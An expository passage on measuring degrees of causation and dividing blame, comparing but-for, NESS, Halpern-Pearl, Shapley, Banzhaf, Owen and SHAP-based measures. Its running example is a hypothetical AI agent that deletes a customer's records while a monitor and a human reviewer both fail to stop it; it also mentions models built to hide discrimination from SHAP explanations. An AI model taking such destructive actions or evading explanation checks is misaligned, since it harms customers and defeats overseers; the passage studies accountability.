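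If two companies each dump a full ten units and a third then does the same, the formula 1/(k+1) lowers each original company's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1/3, though neither has changed what it did. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs think this must be wrong, since wrongdoers could then reduce their responsibility by inviting friends to join in. They borrow the name "pie fallacy" for the assumption that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. They explain the contrary intuition about the 11–0 election by suggesting that when many people do something, it starts to look normal, and that this normality, rather than the number of causes, may partly excuse each of them.

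If they are right, 1/(k+1) is a poor guide to blame for the deleted records. With an attentive reviewer, the monitor's fault would have had degree 1. The reviewer's inattention cuts that to 1/2, as if one failure of oversight made the other less serious. Compensation, however, does divide a fixed sum, the customer's loss. If equally placed parties pay equal amounts, each pays less when another joins. No formula for dividing compensation can avoid this, so a criterion that suits blame may not suit compensation.

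### Can we do without degrees?

The usual case for degrees of causation starts from everyday practice. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, set it out in this form:

1. Some practice is reasonable, such as holding one polluter more culpable than another.
2. It is reasonable only if causation comes in degrees.
3. So causation comes in degrees.

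They grant the first premise and deny the second. Suppose two people each release ten litres of toxic liquid near a lake. All of the first person's liquid reaches the water, while all but a drop of the second person's evaporates first. We could say that the first person was more of a cause of the pollution. We could equally say that the first person caused more of the pollution, in which case only the pollution has to come in degrees.

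This works whenever the harm divides into parts, and it answers several of Demirtas's examples. Demirtas describes a ten-gallon tank into which Suzy pours seven gallons of water and Timmy three, to show that two necessary contributions can still differ in size. Suzy may well be more of a cause of the full tank, but we need only say that she supplied more of the water.

This approach does not work for the deleted records, at least as the table describes them, because the customer either keeps the records or loses them, and no separate part of the loss can be attributed to the monitor. Baron and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for a death with two causes and recommend "cutting out the middleman". Anyone who claims that one party was more of a cause than another has to say why, perhaps because its conduct was closer to being necessary or raised the probability of the death by more. We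 can use that fact to assign responsibility directly, without calling it a degree of causation. We can still use 1/(k+1) or Braham and van Hees's counts if someone can explain why what the formula counts should affect what a party owes.

Showing that degrees of causation are dispensable does not show that they don't exist, so Baron and colleagues add a further argument:

1. To govern responsibility, degrees of causation must put the causes of an outcome in one overall ranking.
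2. Such a ranking has to combine several dimensions, including closeness to necessity and closeness to sufficiency.
3. No method of combining them meets every reasonable condition.
4. So nothing can do the job that people want degrees of causation to do.

They illustrate the second premise with their own paper. Suppose that one author had the idea, another put in most of the hours on references and tidying, and a third wrote most of the words. Each ranks first on a different measure. The third premise rests on the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, originally a result about combining individual preferences. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of combining rankings into a complete overall ranking can meet four conditions at once: it handles any pattern of rankings, respects unanimity, compares two options without regard to a third, and does not follow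 the same one ranking every time.

The argument is weaker than it looks because Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. If the dimensions are numbers on a common scale, the theorem doesn't rule out taking a weighted average, though someone would still have to choose and defend the weights. The ranking is also sometimes easy. By every measure described so far, the agent is the most responsible for the deleted records, and the monitor and the reviewer are tied behind it. The size of the gap is still in dispute, and the philosophical arguments do little to settle it.

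### What people judge

In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg defend degrees of "token" causation, meaning causation on a specific occasion. They offer no single formula for measuring these degrees and reject the demand for one, which they take to be the main assumption behind the arguments of Sartorio and of Baron and colleagues. They point out that nutritionists disagree about how to score a diet but agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease, and that people manage to eat better without a single scale.

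Much of their case comes from psychology. Baron and colleagues had suggested that people who give a middling answer to "Did X cause Y?" may be unsure, citing O'Neill and colleagues (2022), who found that middling answers tended to go with low confidence. Illari and colleagues read the same work differently. In one of its experiments, people judged businesses whose dumped waste had caused contamination. When more businesses were involved, people rated each one as less of a cause, but they were no less confident in their answers. Some participants were completely confident that a business was a weak cause, so uncertainty evidently explains only some of the middling answers.

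Other experiments had similar results. Spellman (1997) told people exactly how much each event had changed the probability of an outcome, and their ratings rose with the size of the change. In studies of team contests, including a cooking contest, participants rated each member's contribution to the team's result from 0 to 100. When the team needed only one high score, participants rated each of three high scorers lower than a lone high scorer. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings closely.

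People's causal judgments also depend on how probable each event was, which 1/(k+1) leaves out. Kominsky and colleagues (2015) described a game in which a player wins by rolling a six and also tossing heads. People rated the six as more of a cause of the win than the heads, apparently because a six is rarer. When either event would have been enough and both occur, people instead rate the more probable event higher. Either oversight fault was enough to let the agent's command through, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each fault 1/2. If the pattern for such cases carries over, people would blame a habitually inattentive reviewer's lapse for the lost records more than a rare failure of the monitor.

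Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs caution that many such questionnaires measure how far people agree with "A caused B", which is different from how much they think A caused B. The contest studies avoid this problem by asking directly how much each person contributed. A larger problem is that the experiments show how people judge, not how they ought to. The contest participants divided credit among the high scorers much as someone committing the pie fallacy would, and the popularity of that judgment doesn't make it fair.

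Illari and colleagues make a practical argument that this objection doesn't refute. A British government map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. A list of all 108 is not much use to people trying to lower the obesity rate, who need to know which causes matter most before they can choose where to act. In experiments across 16 subject areas, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) found that people made better decisions when they saw only the causal information relevant to the choice than when they saw a complex causal model. With the most complex models, they did no better than with no information at all. An engineer investigating a failed AI system may also face too many causes, and a rough ranking could be valuable even if nobody can defend its exact numbers.

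Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents, though, that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Braham and van Hees were similarly cautious about their own measure of causal shares. In their example, soldiers must obey the highest-ranking officer who gives an order. A junior officer orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner, and a senior officer who could have countermanded the order stands by in silence. The order and the silence have equal causal shares in the execution, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible because he had the authority to stop it. Similarly, the equal shares of the monitor and the reviewer do not settle whether the people behind the monitor were as much at fault as the reviewer.

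## The Shapley value and its axioms

Braham and van Hees had to divide by a total count to make their shares add up to 1. The Shapley value gives shares that add up without this division. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. It was originally meant, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), to fairly divide a surplus several producers had earned together, but the same arithmetic works for a loss.

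The formula applies to a coalition game, which consists of a set N of n parties and a function v that assigns a number to every coalition S. The table for the deleted records is a coalition game with three parties. The empty coalition should have value 0. If some harm would have happened even with everyone at the baseline, we subtract that harm from every entry. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that this leaves every marginal contribution unchanged.

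### Averaging over orders

Party i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the harm with i added minus the harm without it. The contribution depends on who is already in S. For example, the monitor's fault adds the whole loss when S is {A} but nothing when S is {A, H}.

Suppose we switch the parties one at a time from their baseline to their actual conduct, and charge each party the harm that its switch adds. The charges always sum to v(N), but the individual charges depend on the order. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* give the example of people forming a group to get a bulk discount. The founders may pay large setup costs, while latecomers benefit from a group that is already big. Shapley's solution is to average each party's charge over all possible orders.

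For the deleted records there are six:

| Order of arrival | Harm added by the agent | Harm added by the monitor | Harm added by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, M, H | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, H, M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M, A, H | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M, H, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H, A, M | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H, M, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the top row, the agent's command adds nothing because both oversight layers are still working. The monitor's fault then lets the command through, and the reviewer, added last, contributes nothing because the records are already lost. The agent completes the loss in every order except the two in which it comes first, so its share of a $100,000 loss is about $66,667. The monitor and the reviewer get about $16,667 each. The orders are used only for the calculation and don't represent the sequence of actual events.

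Listing orders soon becomes impractical, since ten parties have 3,628,800 of them. But many orders repeat the same comparison. If the members of S arrive before party i, they can do so in |S|! orders, and the n − |S| − 1 parties that come after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.) Party i's Shapley value, written φᵢ(v), is therefore a weighted sum over all the coalitions S that leave i out:

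φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

With three parties, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The agent adds 1 to {M}, to {H} and to {M, H}, so its value is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3, as before. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) points out that every size of coalition gets the same total weight.

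Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, apply the formula to which groups could have prevented the harm by acting differently. In one of their examples, a prisoner dies if guard 3 fires a loaded gun, or if guard 1 loads another gun and guard 2 fires it. Preventing the death takes guard 3 and at least one of the others, so guard 3 gets 2/3 of the responsibility and the others get 1/6 each.

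Applying their question to the deleted records also gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The agent could have prevented the loss alone, while the monitor and the reviewer could have prevented it only together. The Shapley value is the same whether we count the harm that parties add or the harm that they could have prevented, because adding parties in one order is the same as withdrawing them in the reverse order, and the average includes both orders.

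### The four axioms

An average over orders is a reasonable compromise, but so are many other formulas. The main argument for this one is that it follows from four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares of all the parties add up to v(N), the total harm.
- **Symmetry:** if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j get equal shares.
- **Null player:** if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then i's share is 0.
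- **Additivity:** for any two harm functions v and w with the same parties, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

For the deleted records, efficiency means that the charges add up to the full $100,000 loss. Symmetry gives the monitor and the reviewer equal shares. Under the null player axiom, the company's accountant is charged nothing, because the accountant makes no difference in any coalition. This is the strong reading of "changed nothing", and the monitor doesn't meet it. Fixing the monitor alone would have saved nothing on the day, but its fault does make a difference when the reviewer is attentive.

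Additivity is less intuitive. Suppose the same command also causes an outage that costs the customer $40,000. Additivity requires each party's shares of the two separate bills to add up to its share of a single $140,000 bill. *The Shapley value* describes this as natural for shared costs and expected losses, but acknowledges that the axiom is harder to justify when the two games might affect each other.

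Shapley listed only three axioms. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* presents them, efficiency requires that if a coalition T contains everyone who ever makes a difference, its members' shares add up to v(T). Anyone outside T therefore gets nothing, so efficiency includes the null player axiom.

### Why only one formula fits

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms for every coalition game. The proof starts with very simple games and builds the rest from them.

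In a unanimity game, the harm is 1 if every member of some fixed coalition T is present and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine each party's share. Parties outside T never change the harm, so they get 0. Parties inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. These shares must add up to 1, so each member of T gets 1/|T|.

Any harm function is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by some number, and there is only one way to write it as such a sum. For the deleted records, using u with a subscript for the unanimity game on that coalition, it is

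v = u_AM + u_AH − u_AMH

We subtract one term because the other two would count the loss twice when all three parties are present. Additivity lets us divide each term separately and add the results. The agent gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. The monitor gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 because it has no part in u_AH, and the reviewer gets the same. The axioms determine every step of this division, and the average over orders satisfies them.

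The theorem needs all four axioms. An equal split among everyone violates only the null player axiom, because it assigns a share to parties like the accountant. Assigning each party its marginal contribution in a single fixed order violates only symmetry, and an equal split among the parties that aren't null players violates only additivity. Anyone who rejects one of the axioms can therefore choose other rules, and the theorem is no reason for them to prefer Shapley's.

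Additivity is the axiom people most often want to avoid, and Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, replaced it with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a party's marginal contribution to every coalition stays the same or rises when the game changes, its share must not fall. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, so the null player axiom need not be assumed either.

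A change to the running case shows what strong monotonicity requires. Suppose that an attentive reviewer would have noticed 60 per cent of destructive commands even without a flag. The expected harm for {A, M} then falls from 1 to 0.4, and the rest of the table stays the same. The monitor's fault now adds less harm to {A} and no more to any other coalition, so its share must not rise. The reviewer's inattention adds more to {A, M} and no less elsewhere, so the reviewer's share must not fall. The Shapley value moves as required:

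| | Agent | Monitor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer depends on flags | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Attentive reviewer would catch 60% without a flag | 17/30 | 1/15 | 11/30 |

The reviewer's share more than doubles, although the customer has lost the same records. This seems right, because the reviewer's attention would have been worth more.

Young's axiom is a better foundation than additivity for dividing blame, since it makes a party's share depend only on its own marginal contributions. But it doesn't guarantee that better conduct reduces a party's blame. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that an agent's Shapley share can rise after the agent changes its behaviour in a way that improves the group's result.

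### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index keeps the marginal contributions and simplifies the weights. It gives every coalition of the other parties the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹:

βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The Banzhaf value averages what a party adds to every coalition of the other parties, weighting each coalition equally. Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965, both in work on voting power. With three parties, the others can form four coalitions, counting the empty one. The agent adds the loss to three of the four, so its share is 3/4. The monitor and the reviewer each add it to one, so each has a share of 1/4. The shares sum to 1.25, so the parties would pay $125,000 for a $100,000 loss.

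*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, confirms that Banzhaf's satisfies all the classical axioms except efficiency. The blame it assigns can therefore add up to more or less than the total. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated four agents that all made the wrong move at every step, and varied how many had to switch to correct the outcome. When two had to switch, the Banzhaf index assigned more than the total blame. Each agent is decisive in three of the eight coalitions of the others, so the four indices sum to 1.5. If all four had to switch, each would be decisive in only one coalition, and the indices would sum to 0.5.

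In exchange, the Banzhaf index is 2-efficient, which means that if two parties merge, the merged party's index equals the sum of their separate indices. A company that answers for both the agent and the monitor has an index of 3/4 + 1/4 = 1, whether we count it as one party or two. Its Shapley share is 5/6 if we count it as two parties and 1 if we count it as one.

The measures so far give these results for the deleted records:

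| Measure | Agent | Monitor | Reviewer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | – |
| NESS test | Cause | Cause | Cause | – |
| Halpern-Pearl, original and updated | Cause | Cause | Cause | – |
| Halpern-Pearl, modified | Cause | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | – |
| Degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Braham and van Hees, minimal sets | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
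| Braham and van Hees, all sets | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

(Degree of blame is missing because it depends on what each party believed.)

The Banzhaf index and the Shapley value give the same ranking as the earlier measures, but dividing a bill also depends on how much larger one share is than another. The agent's share is twice the monitor's in some rows of the table, three times in others, and four times under the Shapley value.

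The Shapley value gives the most lopsided result because it gives more weight than the Banzhaf index to {M, H}, where the agent is decisive, and less to {A}, where the monitor is. These weights follow from the axioms, but they would be hard to explain to whoever pays for the agent's mistakes. Baier and colleagues warn against comparing their values across different models or different runs of events, so an agent with a share of 2/3 in this incident wasn't necessarily more responsible than one with a share of 1/2 in another.

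### What a harm function leaves out

When Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the bottle, the harm function is 0 if nobody throws and 1 for every other coalition. The two are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each a share of 1/2. They would get the same shares if both rocks had hit the bottle at once. Halpern finds the same fault in a causal model that has variables only for the throws and the shattering, but he can add variables for the hits. A harm function can't include them, because it lists only who acted and how much harm resulted.

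Any other symmetric rule that depends only on the harm function would also treat Suzy and Billy alike. Similarly, the Shapley value gives the monitor and the reviewer 1/6 each whether flags arrive as alerts or wait in a queue.

Baier and colleagues think Suzy and Billy should share responsibility equally. They object that Halpern clears Billy by imagining a world in which he throws and his rock fails to hit, an outcome no one in the story could choose. They also replace the children with two assassins who shoot at the same moment, each unaware of the other. We would hold both responsible, even though physics may determine whose bullet arrives first.

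This is persuasive about blame, because the assassins did the same thing with the same intention, but much less persuasive about causation. If only one bullet had reached the victim, a coroner would want to know who fired it, as would a court deciding between murder and attempted murder. An investigator who wants to know which process did the damage has to establish that separately, from logs or the system's design, and decide who counts as a party before applying the formula.

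### Sharing credit and choosing what to do

People in the effective altruism movement try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. They often measure a donor's counterfactual impact, which is the value of the world with the donor's contribution minus its value without it. This is a numerical version of the but-for test and has the same problem, because the donors' individual impacts may not add up to their combined impact.

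Sempere's essay *Shapley values* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each donate $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project needs both donations, so each donor can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, and together they claim 30. Conversely, Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so neither has any counterfactual impact. The same can happen with harm. Suppose ten people each replicate and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all 10 million units of damage. Each person's counterfactual share is 0, while their Shapley share is 1 million.

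The Shapley value is clearly the better accounting method in all these cases, but Sempere also wants people to use it to choose their projects. For example, twenty people might be able to either join a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or work separately and produce 10 units each. In the joint project, everyone has a counterfactual impact of 100, so nobody sees a reason to leave. But everyone's Shapley value there is only 5, so people who maximise their Shapley value will leave, and the total rises from 100 to 200.

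Now suppose that nineteen of them have already joined and can't withdraw. The twentieth can complete the project, for a total of 100, or work alone, for a total of 10. A Shapley share of 5 is still less than 10, so someone who decides by Shapley share will work alone, and the world will be 90 units worse off.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested applying the Shapley value only to people whose decisions are still "live", and treating everyone else's decisions as part of the environment. The twentieth person is then the only party, so their Shapley value equals their counterfactual impact, which is 100. This is the right answer, but it gives up what distinguishes the Shapley value from counterfactual impact. Counterfactual reasoning is also not quite as bad in the original example as it looks. Under it, each person should stay if the others are staying and leave if they are leaving, so it doesn't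 push anyone into the joint project. Once they have all joined, it gives each of them no reason to leave while the others stay, but a conversation might solve that.

Manheim argues in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* that the decisions of other large funders are usually still open, because these funders adjust their spending to what everyone else does. In one example, three teams are working on a vaccine, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Each team has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 per cent. If a vaccine is worth only three times what a team costs, each team will calculate that it isn't worth funding, and there may be no vaccine.

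A commenter replied that the figure of 12.5 per cent assumes that the other two teams will go ahead. If they might drop out for the same reason, the figure is wrong, and if both did drop out, the remaining team would be worth one and a half times its cost. The commenter also gave a counterexample to choosing by Shapley value when all the teams are still deciding. Suppose success is worth 8 and each team costs 2. The expected gain, after costs, is 2 with one team, 2 with two teams and 1 with three. With three teams, each has a positive Shapley value of 1/3, so all three go ahead and the gain is 1. A third team reasoning counterfactually would have stayed out, because joining the other two lowers the gain by 1. Vasco Grilo answered that a positive value shows only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that a team should also compare taking part with its other options. That is fair,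 but it doesn't help a team whose only other option is to do nothing.

The two measures serve different purposes. Dividing credit or a bill means scoring something that has already happened, so it makes sense for the scores to add up to the total. Choosing what to do means comparing the results of the available actions, given what others have done or are likely to do, and those results need not add up to any particular total. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an "a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player", which assesses a player's position in a game but doesn't show how the player should act.

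The company with the deleted records needs to treat these questions separately. The monitor's share of the past loss is 1/6, but repairing the monitor will prevent all of the next such loss if the reviewer has started reading flags, and none of it otherwise.

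## Who counts as a party, and what each is compared with

The monitor's share of 1/6 depends on counting three parties and on the eight harms entered in the table. An investigator has to choose both before applying the Shapley formula. Two investigators who agree on everything that happened to the deleted records could choose differently, apply the formula correctly, and still assign the same reviewer different shares of the blame.

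### Splitting and merging parties

Suppose the destructive command had two sources. Flawed training data had taught the agent to clear space by deleting old records, and over-broad permissions let it delete anything. Clean data would have prevented the command, and so would narrower permissions. If we replace the agent with two parties, the data (D) and the permissions (P), the harm function becomes d × p × max(m, h). As a sum of unanimity games, it is

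v = u_DPM + u_DPH − u_DPMH

The data and the permissions each get 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 5/12. The monitor and the reviewer each get 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, half of what they had before, although the oversight has not changed.

Merging parties can shift the shares in the opposite direction. If one firm supplies both the monitor and the reviewer, we can count it as a single party that either oversees the agent properly or doesn't. The loss then requires both a bad command and a failure by the oversight firm, so each gets a share of 1/2.

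| Parties on the list | Agent's side | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Data, permissions, monitor, reviewer | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Agent, monitor, reviewer | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent, oversight firm | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Oversight's part of the $100,000 bill therefore runs from about $16,667 to $50,000. It falls further if we divide the agent's side into more elements. With n elements, all of them necessary for the command, the monitor and the reviewer together get 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)) of the bill. It is rarely hard to list ten necessary elements, and with ten the share is 1/66, or about $1,500.

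Splitting a side can also reduce its total. Suppose instead that the training data had two bad batches, either of which would have taught the agent the habit. If we replace the agent with the two batches, each of the four parties gets 1/4, and the agent's side falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

The other measures have versions of this problem too. The degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), handles the agent's split into data and permissions well, because the monitor and the reviewer both stay at 1/2. But if the monitor and the reviewer merge into one oversight firm, the firm is a but-for cause and gets 1. The Banzhaf index preserves the combined total of two parties that merge, but the merger can change the other parties' indices. When the monitor and the reviewer merge, their total stays at 1/2 while the agent's index drops from 3/4 to 1/2. When the agent splits, the monitor's index falls from 1/4 to 1/8.

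### Fixing the groups in advance

In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for parties that have already been sorted into groups. The Owen value averages each party's marginal contributions over only the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. The members' shares add up to the Shapley value their group would get as a single party.

This handles the split of the agent's faults into data and permissions. If those two form a group and the monitor and the reviewer each stand alone, the data and the permissions each get 1/3 of the blame, and the monitor and the reviewer each return to 1/6. Listing the agent's faults separately then no longer reduces anyone else's share.

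But someone still has to choose the groups, and the deleted records allow several plausible choices:

| Groups | Agent | Monitor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Monitor and reviewer, because they share a function | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent and monitor, if one vendor sold both | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Agent and reviewer, if one company runs both | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The reviewer owes $25,000 in two of these rows but nothing in the vendor's row, where the reviewer always arrives before or after the whole group. If the reviewer arrives before the group, there is no command to stop yet, and if the reviewer arrives after it, the records are already gone. The arithmetic is correct, but few customers would accept that an inattentive reviewer owes nothing because the same vendor supplied the agent and the monitor.

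### Firms, collectives and records of who did what

One way to choose the parties is to borrow from company law. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers harm caused by large networks of AI agents, for which perhaps no single agent is fully responsible. It notes that the law already holds a firm liable as one entity, rather than its individual employees, and suggests building similar legal and technical structures for collectives of agents.

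Counting a collective as one party has a clear advantage for software, because agents can copy themselves and create sub-agents. If every agent counts as a party, the system's own behaviour changes the number of parties and therefore everyone's share. A collective that counts as one party gets the same share however many members it has. But a single share doesn't help an engineer find the agent that needs repair.

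Grouping agents by owner also requires knowing who owns them. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent, including those created by other agents, to carry a cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. They also want tamper-proof logs so that an overseer can trace a harm back through a chain of interactions. These records would make grouping by owner practical, but they aren't evidence that it is fairer than grouping by function.

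Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, go further and propose a formula. ("Provenance" here means a record of where each component came from and what it did.) They start with a dictionary that assigns each model, tool and skill to the people or firms that developed, deployed or maintain it. The causal contribution of party p is then

κ(p) = probability of the harm in the actual run − probability of the harm with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised

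A party p's responsibility is proportional to κ if p could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as standards bodies, so that the total is 1.

Subtracting the second term of this formula from the first gives a probabilistic but-for test, which, like any but-for test, has trouble with overdetermination. For the deleted records, κ is 1 for whoever answers for the agent. If different firms maintain the monitor and employ the reviewer, κ is 0 for both. Hu and colleagues' "non-evasion" rule gives every foreseeable contributor a positive share, but only where κ is positive. If one firm answers for both oversight layers, its κ is 1, so its liability depends on an entry in the dictionary.

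Hu and colleagues also trained monitors to predict from the early part of an agent's run whether the run would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance. In one set of web-browsing tasks, runs in which the agent typed a misaligned search query had a failure risk of 0.51. Hu and colleagues trace such queries to the developer of the search skill, who hadn't specified what the skill should retrieve, but tracing them to the developer is a human judgment. The risk score shows that these runs often fail, but it doesn't show that a better specification would have prevented the failures.

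The logs would still be valuable, since nobody can assign a share to a contributor that left no trace. Hu and colleagues leave open where one component ends and another begins, and call for help from law and ethics. A sensible starting point is to choose the parties according to the purpose of assigning blame. For compensation, a party should be someone who can pay and could have acted differently, while for repair it should be the smallest thing that someone can change. Investigators should settle the list of parties before calculating shares, and publish the shares under any other list they considered reasonable.

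### What would have been there instead?

So far the calculations have compared the inattentive reviewer with an attentive one. Suppose we instead compare the reviewer with no reviewer. Without a reviewer, nobody acts on a flag, so the agent's command destroys the records in every coalition that includes the agent. The harm function becomes v = a. The agent's share rises to 1, and the monitor's and reviewer's shares both drop to 0. The monitor's share drops even though its own baseline hasn't changed, because a working monitor can't prevent the harm if nobody acts on its flags in any coalition.

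Other baselines give other answers:

| Baseline | Agent | Monitor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone does what they should | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| No reviewer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The reviewer's usual conduct, which is to read one flag in ten | 29/30 | 1/60 | 1/60 |
| A typical rival agent, which would issue the command half the time | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

(The last two rows use expected harm, and each changes only the baseline it names.)

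The third row is the most worrying because it measures people against their own usual conduct. A reviewer who almost never reads flags has hardly departed from that baseline, so habitual carelessness becomes a defence. The fourth row creates a similar problem for a whole industry. An agent looks better when its competitors are dangerous, and more of the blame goes to the people who were supposed to catch its mistakes.

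All of these baselines are mathematically valid. Comparing the reviewer with no reviewer is right for a company deciding whether a reviewer is worth paying for. It is a poor way to divide the customer's loss, because the customer was relying on a reviewer who did the job. Negligence law uses a standard of reasonable care for much the same reason.

### SHAP and the missing features

Researchers who explain machine-learning predictions have argued over baselines for years, mostly because of SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), a method Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Its parties are a model's input features, such as a loan applicant's income and age. SHAP divides the difference between the model's prediction for one input and its average prediction among these features.

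To calculate a feature's share, SHAP needs to know what the model would predict without it. Most models can't run with an input missing, so something has to fill the gap. There are two common ways to do this:

- Conditional filling averages the model's predictions over cases that match the known features. If we know only that an applicant is 70 years old, we fill in the incomes of 70-year-olds.
- Interventional filling sets the known features to their actual values and draws the missing ones from everybody, whether or not the combination is realistic.

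Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the model outputs 1, which is 1/2 more than its average output, so there is 1/2 to divide between the two inputs.

| Known features | Expected output above average, conditional | Expected output above average, interventional |
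|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under conditional filling, knowing x2 is as informative as knowing x1, so each gets 1/4. Under interventional filling, x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0.

Conditional filling satisfies the null player axiom even though it gives a share to x2, an input that the model ignores. The axiom applies to the harm function, not the model, and in the conditional column x2 changes the function's value when it arrives first. The axioms ensure only that the formula treats the table fairly, whether or not the table describes the system fairly.

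Janzing and colleagues argue that filling should be interventional, because a program's inputs cause its output and we want to know what happens when we change them. The SHAP software was often doing this already. Lundberg and Lee had defined their method with conditional filling, but it was hard to compute, so they used the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop people from changing the approximation to bring it closer to conditional filling.

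### Critics of SHAP

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between the two fillings a catch-22. Interventional filling gives the model impossible inputs. For example, if a third feature is the product of the first two, the method will give the model combinations in which it isn't. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may mean very little. Someone can also exploit this to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe models, built by Slack and others in 2020, that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

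Conditional filling avoids impossible inputs, and it can reveal that a harmless-looking feature is a proxy for a sensitive one, as a postcode can be for race. But it brings back the problem of who counts as a party, because Kumar and colleagues prove that adding a redundant copy of a feature can change every share. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 only if two independent features, A and B, are both 1, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, there is 3/4 to divide, and A and B get 3/8 each. If we add a feature C that always equals B, A's share rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each. Together, B and C get 1/3, less than the 3/8 B got alone, even though the model makes the same predictions.

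As a remedy, Frye and colleagues suggested using causal knowledge to average only over orders that put causes before their effects, which gives up the symmetry axiom. If C must come after both A and B, A and B return to their original shares of 3/8 each and C gets nothing. If C need only come after B, C still gets nothing, but A keeps its 5/12 and B gets 1/3. Kumar and colleagues reasonably consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

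*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders and uses the causal knowledge in the filling instead. Suppose x2 causes x1 in the real world. For the model that reads only x1, setting x2 to 1 would also set x1 to 1, so x2 gets 1/4, all of it for its indirect effect. If x1 causes x2 instead, setting x2 does not change x1, and x2 gets 0. This is more informative than the answer from either standard filling, but it requires knowing which input causes the other.

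A different criticism applies even when the features are independent and both fillings agree. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. This is close to the strong NESS test. One of the paper's counterexamples has three features. If x3 is 0, the model outputs x1, and if x3 is 1, it outputs x2. At (1, 1, 1), with every input equally likely, the Shapley values are 0.125 for x1, 0.375 for x2 and exactly 0 for x3, even though x3 is relevant because x2 and x3 form one of these minimal sets.

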